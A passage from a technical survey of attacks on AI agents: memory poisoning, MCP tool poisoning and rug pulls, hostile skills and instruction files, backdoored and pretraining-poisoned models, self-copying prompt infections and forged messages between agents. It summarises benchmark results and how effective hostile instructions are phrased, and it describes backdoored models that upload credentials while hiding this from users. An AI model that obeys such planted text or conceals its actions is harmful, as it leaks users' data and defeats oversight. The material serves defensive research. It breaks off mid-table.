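In *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues studied what they call sleeper memory poisoning. A document makes the assistant save a false memory about its user, and the memory has no effect until the assistant recalls it in a later conversation. The attacker takes no part in that conversation and can't see what is already in memory.

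They wanted one template that would work with any document and any false memory. One language model proposed templates, and a second examined the failures and suggested improvements. They also reworded the false memories to bring them closer in the embedding space to likely future requests.

Their test set paired 700 documents, including news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories. Of these, 500 were meant to change how the assistant talked and 200 how it acted. They tested retrieval and use separately from writing, because a model that rarely saved the false memory would otherwise have given them too few cases. These are the results for the memories meant to change actions, with later requests on a related subject:

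| Model | Written | Retrieved | Acted on, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

With the stages combined, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. A false preference about invoices would therefore rarely affect a request about flights. That limits the damage but also gives the owner fewer chances to notice something wrong.

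Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much less likely to save false memories, but once it had retrieved one, it still acted on it 60% of the time. The software around the model also matters, since GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when Pulipaka and colleagues gave it a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

They also tried some of the attacks that had worked in the laboratory on the live web versions of three products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. Because these attacks had already succeeded once, the figures don't estimate how often a new attack would succeed. The tests also covered only the first of the three stages.

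Cisco researchers found a separate method, MemoryTrap, for compromising Claude Code's memory. In the Help Net Security interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco's Idan Habler explains that the method let an attacker influence both the agent's persistent memory and other sources of instructions it trusted. Cisco has disclosed the method, and it no longer works.

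### What happens to a planted entry over time

An agent keeps writing to its memory after an attack, which can bury a false entry or copy it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked this in five memory systems in *MemoryDojo*. They added one hostile text to a tool result during the first task, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks. The first three columns of numbers show results on related tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, using hostile text that another model had refined for each memory system. The last column shows results on a mixture of tasks that began after about 50 harmless conversations.

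| Memory system | Written | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks serving the attacker's aim | The same, after a long harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

Graphiti almost always stored the text but often didn't return it, because its search returns short statements about how things are related instead of the full record. An entry's presence in memory is therefore a poor predictor of how much harm it will do.

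The much lower rates in the last column partly reflect the different tasks. But the false entries surfaced much more often when Yang and colleagues ran the same mixture without the earlier conversations. In a large memory, a false entry competes with more entries, as in the MINJA tests. Even so, the attack on Memora succeeded at least once in 45% of these longer runs.

In all five systems, some of the hostile text also spread to new entries. An agent that acts on a false preference may save a record of what it did, which then looks like a precedent. In the tests on related tasks, 37% to 63% of the tasks in which hostile text resurfaced involved one of these later copies.

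### Provenance, expiry and rollback

A provenance label records where an entry came from. The billing preference would carry the label "email from an outside sender", and the software could refuse to use such entries for payments. Dash and colleagues recommend this but did not test it.

Summaries are hard to label because they mix sources. If one outside email is enough to make a whole summary untrusted, an assistant that works mainly with email will have little memory it can rely on. If the software doesn't count the email as a source, the false preference will be treated as the owner's own. The software would also have to enforce the labels itself, since the model might not follow them, just as it can fail to follow role tags.

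The assistant could also ask its owner before saving anything doubtful. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* reports that the security company Forcepoint suggests giving each new memory a risk score, then rejecting, quarantining or flagging the riskiest. Reviewing doubtful memories takes up the owner's time, and a malicious memory that looks like a plausible preference might get a low risk score. When Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o look for risky questions in general, it caught 123 of 135 attacks on one medical dataset but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions.

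Telling the model not to save memories when outside documents instruct it to has fewer drawbacks. With an optimised version of this instruction, Pulipaka and colleagues cut the rate at which GPT-5.4 saved false memories about behaviour from 99.4% to zero, and the model still saved what its user asked it to. An attack adapted to the defence raised the rate to only 2.6% on GPT-5.4, but it succeeded 64.6% of the time on Kimi K2.6.

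Expiry means deleting entries after a set time. A two-week limit would have removed the billing preference before the owner sent the invoice, but it would also delete the owner's real preferences, which the owner would then have to repeat. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant an entry just before the victim uses the agent, so no practical limit is short enough to stop every attack. Copying can also keep an entry's content past the limit, because a new entry based on an old one normally gets a new date. To prevent this, the software would have to record which old entries the model read before writing the new one, and carry over the original date.

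Rollback restores the memory to an earlier state, so it requires saved versions and a good idea of when the false entry arrived. If the owner discovers the redirected invoice after three weeks, neither rollback nor deletion can retrieve it from the attacker. Restoring the version from before the newsletter also erases everything else the assistant has learned since. Deleting only the false preference preserves the rest but may leave copies behind. To find those, the software again needs a record of which entries influenced which.

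## Hostile tools, skills and models

Some attacks come from the suppliers of an agent's parts. The assistant's suppliers include the company behind its document tool and the company that provides its model.

### What an agent takes from third parties

| Supplied part | When it usually enters | How long it has an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | When the agent connects to the tool | At every step, even if the agent never uses the tool |
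| Tool result | After a tool call | For the rest of the task |
| Skill | When the agent loads it for a kind of task | For that task, and again whenever the agent loads it |
| Instruction file | When the agent starts work in a folder that contains one | For that session |
| Model weights | When the developer chooses the model | In every task |

An instruction file, often named AGENTS.md, tells a programming agent how to work with the files around it, such as which tests to run. Agents are supposed to obey both instruction files and skills, so an agent that perfectly separated instructions from data would still follow a hostile skill. To avoid this, it would also have to check who wrote the skill and whether the agent's owner trusts that author.

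Model weights add no text to the context. A supplier who tampers with them changes the decision procedure $\pi$ itself.

### How a hostile tool attacks at each step

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The program that contains the agent connects to one or more servers that offer tools. An attacker who runs one of these servers can interfere at five points.

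The first is registration. On connecting, each server sends the names, descriptions and parameters of its tools, and the program puts them in the model's context. With $p$ for the system prompt, $d_1, \dots, d_k$ for the descriptions and $q$ for the user's request, the history begins as

$$h_1 = (p,\, d_1, \dots, d_k,\, q)$$

Every later history contains $h_1$, so a description can influence calls to other companies' tools as well as its own.

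Next, the model reads the tool descriptions and plans its actions. Suppose the document tool's description includes a false rule that all outgoing mail must go through a certain address for security. When the owner asks the assistant to email a client, the assistant uses its ordinary mail tool but enters the attacker's address. The document tool never runs. *MCPTox* tested this attack, which is called tool poisoning (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025).

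The study found that an effective hostile description states when to act, what to do and why it is necessary. Text from InjecAgent, a benchmark for hostile tool results, gives only the action. When used in descriptions, that text succeeded against the small model Qwen3-8B in 0.1% of cases, compared with 41.8% for the study's own descriptions.

The model then chooses a tool. If several tools suit the task, the attacker can promote their own by praising it in its description or giving it a name similar to a trusted tool's.

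After choosing a tool, the model fills in the arguments specified by the tool's parameter list. A hostile tool can include parameters for information it doesn't need. For example, a document converter can include a field for the owner's last ten messages.

Finally, the tool returns a result, which enters the agent's history. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests agents against results that imitate a new message from the user, report a fake error that supposedly only a certain action will fix, or redirect the agent to a second hostile tool. These attacks resemble injections in web pages and emails, but the attacker writes the whole result and knows which call prompted it.

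### Impersonation and changes after approval

A tool that successfully impersonates another receives whatever the agent meant to give the genuine one. In MSB, the impostor has the genuine tool's name with a short suffix, and then returns a false error. This combination succeeded in 14.6% of cases on average and never on GPT-5. But the agent had to make two mistakes:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{impostor chosen}) \times P(\text{error obeyed} \mid \text{impostor chosen})$$

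GPT-5 hardly ever acted on false errors, even when there was no impostor tool, so its score of zero doesn't show that it chose the genuine tool. In another test, a tool's description promoted it and asked for an unnecessary argument. GPT-5 chose that tool and supplied the argument in 86.3% of cases.

A publisher can also offer a harmless tool, wait for people to approve it, and then make it hostile, which security researchers call a rug pull. This works because the server sends the tool's description again when the agent reconnects, and the new text may differ from what the owner approved. The agent's software could save the approved description and ask the owner to approve it again if it changes. That wouldn't reveal a change in the tool's code if the code runs on the publisher's computers.

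### What the two benchmarks found

MCPTox has 1,348 test cases built on 45 live servers with 353 genuine tools. The researchers added the poisoned descriptions themselves, so MCPTox doesn't show that any of these servers was hostile. The benchmark counts an attack as successful if the model makes the harmful tool call, even if the call would have achieved nothing.

Across 20 model settings, the attacks had an average success rate of 36.5%, with the highest rate, 72.8%, against o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in fewer than 3% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training doesn't detect these attacks because each one uses a legitimate tool. Most unsuccessful attacks failed because the model ignored the hostile text. In another 18.9% of failures, the model tried to call the poisoned tool itself, which the benchmark doesn't count as a success but could still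 be dangerous.

Attacks that changed an argument of a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, did best, at 46.7%. Attacks that made the agent call an unrelated tool succeeded in 26.7% or 36.7% of cases, depending on whether the user had asked for the fake tool's function. (The paper's counts for the three types add up to 1,497 instead of 1,348, so these averages may be slightly off.)

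MSB covers more of the process, with 2,000 attack instances in 12 categories. It runs real tools and checks for actual changes, such as an altered file, so many of its successes have system impact. The average success rate across all 12 categories and ten models was 40.4%. The table gives the results for four of the categories:

| Model | Command in description | Unnecessary argument | Result posing as user | False error |
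|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 95.0% | 91.8% | 64.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 92.5% | 65.6% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 36.3% | 7.5% | 19.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.9% | 93.8% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 98.8% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Average of all ten models | 20.2% | 76.5% | 45.7% | 39.2% |

A model that resists one kind of hostile text can still obey another. GPT-5 almost never obeyed tool results that posed as the user or reported a false error, but it followed nearly half of the commands in tool descriptions and 30% of those planted in data that a genuine tool retrieved. It may have obeyed the descriptions most often partly because they reached it inside the system prompt, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

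The high figures for unnecessary arguments overstate the danger, because in the paper's examples the tool requests the name of the agent's language model, which is far less sensitive than a password. A model might be less likely to disclose a password, but these tests can't show whether that is so.

MCPTox and MSB both argue that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but the evidence is mixed. In MCPTox, turning on written reasoning raised the attack success rate for all four sizes of Qwen3 tested, from 23.7% to 58.5% for the 32-billion-parameter version. But with reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter version was less vulnerable than the 8-billion-parameter version. In MSB, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the most user tasks and was also the most vulnerable, yet GPT-5 completed almost as many with a below-average attack success rate of 37.2%. Developers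 have since replaced most of these models, so the absolute rates are out of date.

A third benchmark, *MCPSecBench* (2025), covers 17 types of attack, including some on the protocol and the program that contains the agent. It reports successful attacks on each of its four attack surfaces across Claude, OpenAI's platform and the programming tool Cursor.

### Staying effective through a long task

A poisoned tool description may lose its influence as the context fills up. To test this in *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) disguised a hostile tool as a translator for damaged text. Its description included an instruction to call it whenever a certain garbled string appeared. They then planted the string in another tool's output at different points in a 20-round task.

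Let $\phi(h_t) = 1$ if the history contains the condition for the attack at round $t$, and let $T_m$ be a call to the hostile tool. The attack is $\epsilon$-persistent if

$$\Pr(a_t = T_m \mid h_t) \ge \epsilon \quad \text{for every round } t \text{ with } \phi(h_t) = 1$$

The worst round therefore determines $\epsilon$, which was close to zero for most models. Zhou and colleagues then started the model's written reasoning with a few words mentioning the corrupted text, which raised $\epsilon$ on Qwen-2.5-7B from zero to about 0.9. The model could evidently follow the hostile rule in a long context with a reminder.

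SEAL makes the garbled string itself provide the reminder. It searches for a string $z$ that makes the model likely to write a chosen opening $p_1, \dots, p_M$ in its reasoning:

$$\min_z \; -\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \Pr\big(p_i \mid h(z),\, p_1, \dots, p_{i-1}\big)$$

Here $h(z)$ is a history with the string added. Another term favours strings that look more like ordinary language. The method finds a string for each of many simulated contexts, then combines these strings into one that works in most of the contexts.

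The main test had 52 trials across seven tasks. On Qwen-2.5-7B, plain tool poisoning succeeded in 4 trials and SEAL in 39. On Llama-3.1-8B, plain poisoning succeeded in 38 and SEAL in 47, so the fading that motivated the method depends heavily on the model. Zhou and colleagues also report that strings optimised on these small open models remained effective against GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In this version of the attack, the attacker must both get the tool installed and get the string into something the agent reads.

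### A tool that keeps a copy

A hostile tool can also steal information without disrupting the user's task. In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) wrote tool descriptions that instructed the agent to finish the task and then use a logging tool to record the user's request, the name of the server that handled it, the server's response and the agent's reply.

If the document tool did this, the assistant would summarise the inbox correctly and then send the text of the emails to the outside company. This would require the owner to let the tool run without approving each call, as people often do once a tool has proved useful.

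Hu and colleagues tested 555 requests with four models and five servers. In the 18 combinations of model and server that produced valid tool calls, the agent made the logging call in 63% to 100% of runs. The logged fields were 77% to 96% accurate. In 16 of these combinations, the share of user tasks completed changed by less than seven percentage points. In the other two, both with GPT-5, it fell by about 22 points with GitHub and about 18 points with the map service Mapbox.

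The attack's success against GPT-4o depended on how the instruction was worded. On GitHub tasks, an instruction that only named the logging tool worked at most 12.4% of the time. Specifying when to log, giving a reason and calling the step mandatory raised this to 66.8%. Against Claude Sonnet 4, less structured instructions worked almost every time. The attack also worked in the commercial programs Cursor and Claude Desktop, though these were single demonstrations.

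Logging made GPT-4o use about a third more tokens on the GitHub tasks and added a tool call that a record of its calls would show. An owner who reads only the summary would miss both the extra tokens and the extra call.

### Hostile skills and instruction files in the field

The experiments above use attacks that researchers wrote. Evidence of real hostile tools and skills comes mainly from companies that sell protection against them.

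Ox Security, one such vendor, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. They included MCP servers, agent skills, and packages from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python code. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the MCP servers Ox Security flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code when installed or loaded. Of the flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, none ran code when installed or loaded, and 44% contained instructions to send data out.

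These are shares of the flagged components, so they don't mean that 22% of all MCP servers are hostile. The article doesn't give the number of flagged components, and the shares don't show how many people installed them or whether any agent obeyed them. If the vendor classified the components correctly, the figures suggest that attackers already publish hostile text as well as hostile code.

Ox Security also found that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed. That suggests rug pulls are the less common method, although some of these tools may have had clean versions before Ox Security first saw them. A scan would also miss a tool that has not yet been made malicious.

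The second report, TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, says that in October 2026 the security vendor Forever Security found a hostile AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it contained instructions for an agent to install a malicious npm package and steal session tokens, which let their holder use an account without logging in. The vendor says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage.

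Forever Security reproduced the attack with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The weakness is that a website can put a file in the Downloads folder without asking, and an agent working there may then treat it as instructions from the agent's owner. Forever Security argues that this is not a bug in either product, since both are designed to follow instruction files.

This is good evidence that someone has tried the method outside a laboratory, but it doesn't show how common the method is. The vendor couldn't determine how the file arrived, but assumes that a browser downloaded it from a compromised website. The attack works only if the user starts an agent in that folder or otherwise leads one to the file, so the vendor advises against running agents there.

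### Backdoored agent models

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker can plant one by adding examples of the behaviour to the model's training data. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, describe three forms of this attack on agents. A normal training example contains a request $q$ followed by the agent's steps $a_1, \dots, a_N$, where each step includes both reasoning and action, and the last gives the answer. The attacker changes the steps after some point $j$:

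$$(q,\, a_1, \dots, a_N) \;\longrightarrow\; (\hat q,\, a_1, \dots, a_j,\, \hat a_{j+1}, \dots, \hat a_N)$$

In a query attack, the trigger is in the request $\hat q$. For example, when a user asks for sneakers, a shopping agent searches only for Adidas. In an observation attack, the request is unchanged and the trigger is in something the agent sees while carrying it out. The agent searches normally, but if an Adidas product appears in the results, it buys that product without comparing the others.

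The thought attack instead makes the agent follow steps the attacker chose, while leaving the final answer $a_N$ correct. For example, the agent might always send text to a translation service the attacker picked. A user who checks only the translation would find nothing wrong, even if that service keeps a copy of every text.

In all these examples the trigger is an ordinary word or task, so people set off the backdoor without knowing it. *BadAgent* (2024) also considers an attacker who has direct access to the agent and types in the trigger. In its tests on three agent models, backdoors for tasks such as shopping and running an operating system succeeded more than 85% of the time. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, further training on clean data generally left the success rate above 90%.

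*Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes an indirect way to poison an agent's training data. Developers often collect training examples by letting an agent work on websites and recording what it does. An attacker who plants hostile content on those sites can get poisoned examples into the data without access to the developer's systems.

A more recent attack hides the harmful action as well as the trigger. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models to upload the user's credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. The models did this on at least 99.6% of requests with a 2026 date, usually alongside the tool call the user wanted. In the standard test, none of their replies mentioned the upload, whereas the original model, given the same upload in its history, mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The backdoored models had learned to leave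 it out because the researchers inserted the upload into ordinary training conversations and left the replies unchanged.

Such a model would have behaved normally when tested in 2025. Its scores on 18 standard benchmarks didn't distinguish it from a model trained the same way on clean data.

### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

BadAgent needed at most 500 poisoned examples, but these made up half of the fine-tuning data in its main experiments. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the attack with smaller shares of poisoned data and found Qwen models harder to backdoor this way than Llama models.

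Pallakonda and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data across 161 runs to separate the two effects. No model learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. With about 1,000 or more, most models learned it, regardless of the amount of clean data. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, many models also uploaded credentials without the trigger, which would make the backdoor easy to discover.

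These attackers control the fine-tuning. An outsider can only publish text and hope that a developer includes it in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. But the backdoor only made the models produce nonsense.

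In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tried to plant a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. They added poisoned documents to the pretraining data, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch, and then used clean data to turn each model into an agent.

They compared two kinds of poisoned document. One showed conversations in which an assistant runs the command. The other stated in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about a software change, that the trigger calls for the command. When the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, the 4-billion-parameter agent poisoned with prose ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% when it was poisoned with conversations. Perhaps the later training taught the agent new ways of responding but didn't correct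 what it had learned as a fact.

| Study | Stage | Poisoned data | Planted behaviour | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadAgent* | Fine-tuning | Up to 500 examples | Hidden actions, such as downloading a Trojan | Over 85% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 examples | Uploading credentials | At least 90% in most runs |
| *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* | Pretraining | 250 documents | Nonsense text | All model sizes tested |
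| Hu and colleagues, company file path | Pretraining | 500,000 documents | Running a command | 92.7% of prompts, in 32 tries |
| Hu and colleagues, rare string | Pretraining | 2,500 documents | Running a command | 1.4% of prompts, in 32 tries |

If the tries were independent, a success rate of only 8% per try would produce the 92.7% figure. That may be enough for an attacker, because an agent in regular use gives them many tries. The poisoned documents were only 0.1% of the data, but there were half a million of them, and publishing that many would take an outsider some effort.

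The result for 2,500 documents comes from a single training run with a different trigger, a rare string that the attacker must get into the agent's input. The same trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts with the full half a million documents, so the last two rows of the table don't isolate the effect of the number of documents. Success rose with model size, from 13.1% to 92.7% for the file-path trigger, but commercial models are much larger than any of the models tested, and nobody knows whether the trend continues.

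### What carries over from software supply chains

Ordinary software has similar problems. Attackers publish packages whose names resemble popular ones, or release a clean version followed by a hostile one. Some of the same precautions, such as checking the publisher and keeping to a reviewed version, apply to tools and skills, but they are harder to apply to MCP servers. Ox Security could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages, and 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where nobody else can verify the code.

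Scanning code helps much less, because a scanner looks for suspicious operations, such as opening a network connection during installation. A hostile skill may contain only written instructions, which the agent carries out with its own mail tool, whose code is sound. Confining the document tool to a sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted code, wouldn't help if the tool's description causes the harm and the tool never runs.

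In the AGENTS.md case, the text included an instruction to install a hostile package, so a scanner that missed the text could still have caught the package. But according to TechRadar, the package came from a separate campaign two years earlier and had gone unnoticed until then.

A scanner could instead read the text of tool descriptions and skills, but harmless ones normally consist of instructions too. An instruction to send a copy of every finished document to the owner's address is useful in an archiving tool, but the same instruction could be used to steal the documents if the address belongs to someone else. In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu and colleagues ran two detectors on tool descriptions. One classified all 100 hostile descriptions as safe. The other flagged 91 of them, but also 85.5% of the harmless ones.

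Model weights contain no code or text that a reviewer could read. A digital signature can prove that a model is the one its publisher released, but it does not protect users if the publisher planted a backdoor.

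## Attacks that pass between agents

Developers often split a large job among several agents, each with its own instructions and tools. An agent receives a message from another agent as one more observation $o_t$, which can contain hostile text just as an email can. But the agents have to act on each other's messages to work together, so developers can't simply tell them to treat those messages as untrusted.

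### Where each arrangement relies on trust

Suppose the owner's assistant is replaced by a team of agents, with one each for mail, the calendar and documents. In one arrangement, another agent, the orchestrator, receives the owner's request, gives parts of it to these specialists, called workers, and combines their answers. The workers act on the orchestrator's instructions as if they came from the owner. The orchestrator relies on the workers' reports, often without seeing the emails or files they are based on.

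In a pipeline, each agent passes its output to the next. One agent might read the mail, another summarise it and a third draft replies based entirely on the summary.

Peer agents exchange messages directly and may debate a question or vote on it. This arrangement relies on most of them being sound and not all making the same mistake.

An attacker can exploit the trust between agents by planting instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent, forging messages, or using one agent to reach data that only another can read.

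### Instructions that copy themselves

Suppose the newsletter also contains an instruction to forward it to ten of the owner's contacts, who all use similar assistants. If each of those assistants follows the instruction 30% of the time, a compromised assistant compromises $R = 10 \times 0.3 = 3$ others on average. The expected number of new cases in the $k$th round of forwarding is $R^k$, so five rounds add $3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363$ compromised assistants.

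If a better model cuts compliance to 8%, $R$ falls to 0.8. The outbreak then dies out after reaching $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ assistants on average, including the first. The spread can continue only when $R$ exceeds 1, so a defence can end an outbreak without stopping every attack. (This ignores contacts that the owners have in common, which would slow the spread.)

Gu, Zheng and colleagues studied this kind of spread among agents that view images in *Agent Smith* (2024). They simulated up to a million agents using LLaVA-1.5, a small open model. Each agent had a role, a short chat history and an album of up to ten images. In every round, the software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked the other a question about it. The other agent answered and added the image to its own album.

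The attack was a single image with small changes to its pixels. Gu and colleagues trained it so that an agent would choose it whatever the agent planned to talk about, and would then produce a particular harmful text. Let $\beta$ be the chance that an agent asking a question passes the image to a partner who doesn't have it, and $\gamma$ the chance that an agent loses the image in a given round, because newer ones push it out of the album. The share of agents carrying the image, $c_t$, then follows

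$$c_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,c_t + \frac{\beta\, c_t (1-c_t)}{2}$$

An agent keeps the image for $1/\gamma$ rounds on average and asks the question in half of them, so $R = \beta/(2\gamma)$. In this model the image dies out if $R \le 1$. Otherwise, the share of carriers approaches $1 - 1/R$.

In a test with 256 agents and the image in one album, about 23% of the agents had produced the harmful text by round 8, 94% by round 16 and almost all by round 24. Shrinking the albums to two images, which raises $\gamma$, slowed the spread, cutting the share of agents producing the text in round 16 from 78–90% to 44–56%.

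In the run with a million agents, the attack reached almost all of them within 32 rounds. To save computing time, this run began with copies of the image in 1,024 albums, although the paper's title refers to a single image and its abstract to a single agent. According to the formula, starting from one album would have taken about 14 more rounds under ideal conditions.

The simulation favours the attacker because every agent meets a random partner in each round and always shows it a picture, and because the attacker has the weights of the agents' models. Hostile instructions in plain words, typed or written on an image, compromised none of these agents.

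In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) attacked pipelines in which the first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page and the others planned, summarised and edited. Hostile text in that input told each agent to abandon its task, do something else suited to its tools, and repeat the text for the next agent. To steal data, one agent added database records to the text, and a later agent that could run code sent them out. The plain-text attack worked better on more capable models.

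When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, a version of the attack without the copying instruction had trouble spreading past the second agent, while the self-copying version could compromise the whole pipeline. But when every agent saw the full conversation and the pipeline had more than three agents, the simpler version stole data slightly more often, because copying the text was an extra step that each agent could get wrong.

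GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted these attacks better than GPT-4o, partly because it was less competent. When an attack failed, GPT-4o had usually ignored the hostile text, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had more often miscopied it or made some other mistake.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town where 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents chatted in random pairs, starting with one compromised agent. The hostile text reached all 10 agents after about 5 turns and all 50 after about 11. Each agent retrieved only three memories at a time, chosen partly by the model's ratings of their importance, and the hostile text was written to inflate its own rating. Without this inflation, the number of compromised agents soon fell to zero, as expected with $R$ below 1.

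Later attacks are also designed to survive a restart. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes text that makes an agent copy that text into its configuration file. The agent then follows the text at the start of each session and sends it to other agents. Models tend to reword what they copy, so the attack includes a word-by-word check of each copy. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies text that spreads through files, can cross between different agent programs and still works after a model summarises it.

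### Contamination through shared memory

When agents share a memory or message history, hostile text can reach a later agent without passing through every agent in between. Suppose an agent that reads the text both obeys and copies it with probability $p$. In a pipeline of $n$ agents that see only the previous message, the attack affects the last agent with probability $p^n$. If they share a history, the last agent can read the first agent's copy directly, so the probability is at least $p^2$. For $p = 0.9$ and five agents, the probability is 59% in the pipeline and at least 81% with a shared history. Consistent with this, Lee and Tiwari found that attack success was about 20% lower when agents saw only partial histories.

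A shared store can also pass an attack between agents that never exchange messages, much as it did between users in the medical records attack described earlier. In the owner's team, the mail agent might save the newsletter's false billing preference to shared notes, where the invoicing agent would later find it. Shared histories are only a rough guide to this risk, because a search of a large store may not return the hostile entry.

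### Forged messages

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls none of the agents but can intercept and change the messages sent to one of them. In this attack, called Agent-in-the-Middle (AiTM), a separate language model reads each intercepted message, assesses how far its last instruction advanced the attacker's goal, and writes a new instruction for the victim. The attacker knows the team's task but not how the agents are connected or which models they use.

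He and colleagues tested this on teams of GPT-4o agents answering multiple-choice science questions and writing code. In some tests, the attacker wanted the team to give an answer four letters after the correct one, so that B became F. In others, the goal was to add an unwanted function to a program or to make the team refuse to help. These are success rates with AutoGen, a common framework for building such teams:

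| Attacker's goal | Chain | Tree | Fully connected | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, biology | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Wrong answer, physics | 87.6% | 45.4% | 50.9% | 40.8% |
| Unwanted function, HumanEval coding tasks | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
| Refusal, biology | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 89.2% |

The chain was much more vulnerable than the other arrangements only when the attack aimed to produce wrong answers. Agents in a discussion can object to a plainly wrong answer, but they have less reason to object to an extra function, because the program still does its job.

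Success also depended on the victim's place in the speaking order. In the fully connected team, the wrong-answer attack on biology questions succeeded 43.9% of the time against the second agent to speak and 95.3% against the third.

He and colleagues also attacked two existing systems in which agents play the staff of a software company. In MetaGPT, where the agents work in a chain, at least 75% of attacks succeeded whichever agent they targeted. In ChatDev, attacks on the chief executive and the chief product officer never succeeded, but attacks on the programmer did 60% to 69% of the time. ChatDev specifies the goal and output of each phase, which leaves less room for unrelated instructions.

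Encryption and digital signatures would block an attacker who can only tamper with messages on the network, but not one who has taken over the sender. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) notes that agent teams often lack strict checks of this kind. Its attack uses a language model trained to plan hard-to-notice changes to the messages over several rounds.

### A leak through an orchestrator

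An attacker can also use an agent that lacks access to certain data to influence one that has it. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a team with an orchestrator, a database agent and an agent that sends email. The database had a public table of employees and a private table of their social security numbers. The database agent could read the private table only when the user had permission.

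The attacker had no such permission and planted hostile text in the public table. When a privileged user asked an ordinary question, such as which department Mark worked in, the database agent read the text and fetched the private numbers. It then told the orchestrator to have the numbers emailed to the attacker, and the email agent sent them. The access control worked as designed, because the user who made the request was allowed to see the data. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the hostile request passing through three agents.

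Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 tests on each of five models, using ten attack texts in two versions. In the version where the attacker didn't know the database's structure, GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers about once every 7 to 9 queries, Gemini 2.5 Flash once every 14 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once every 34 to 56. The ranges cover three database sizes. Neither o4-mini nor Claude Sonnet 4 leaked anything in this version.

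Claude Sonnet 4 was less secure in a mixed team. When Claude was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the workers, the team leaked once every 6 to 16 queries. The database agent had paraphrased the hostile instruction, so the suspicious wording never reached the orchestrator. When the roles were reversed, the team leaked at most once every 84 queries.

According to the paper, even one leak per 500 queries could expose a company of 100 people within five days. This assumes that all 100 can access the private table and that each makes one query like those in the tests every day. If only two people had access, reaching 500 queries would take 250 days.

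### Why chains fare badly in one study and well in another

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Matters*, also studied leaks, using a test called MAMA. One agent in a team of four to six received a document containing personal details, while all the agents worked on a related question that didn't require them. Another agent was the attacker. It could only ask for information, on the pretext of needing it for the task. After up to ten rounds, the researchers counted how many of the details appeared in the attacker's output or could be inferred from it. These are the average leakage rates for teams of six:

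| Arrangement | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
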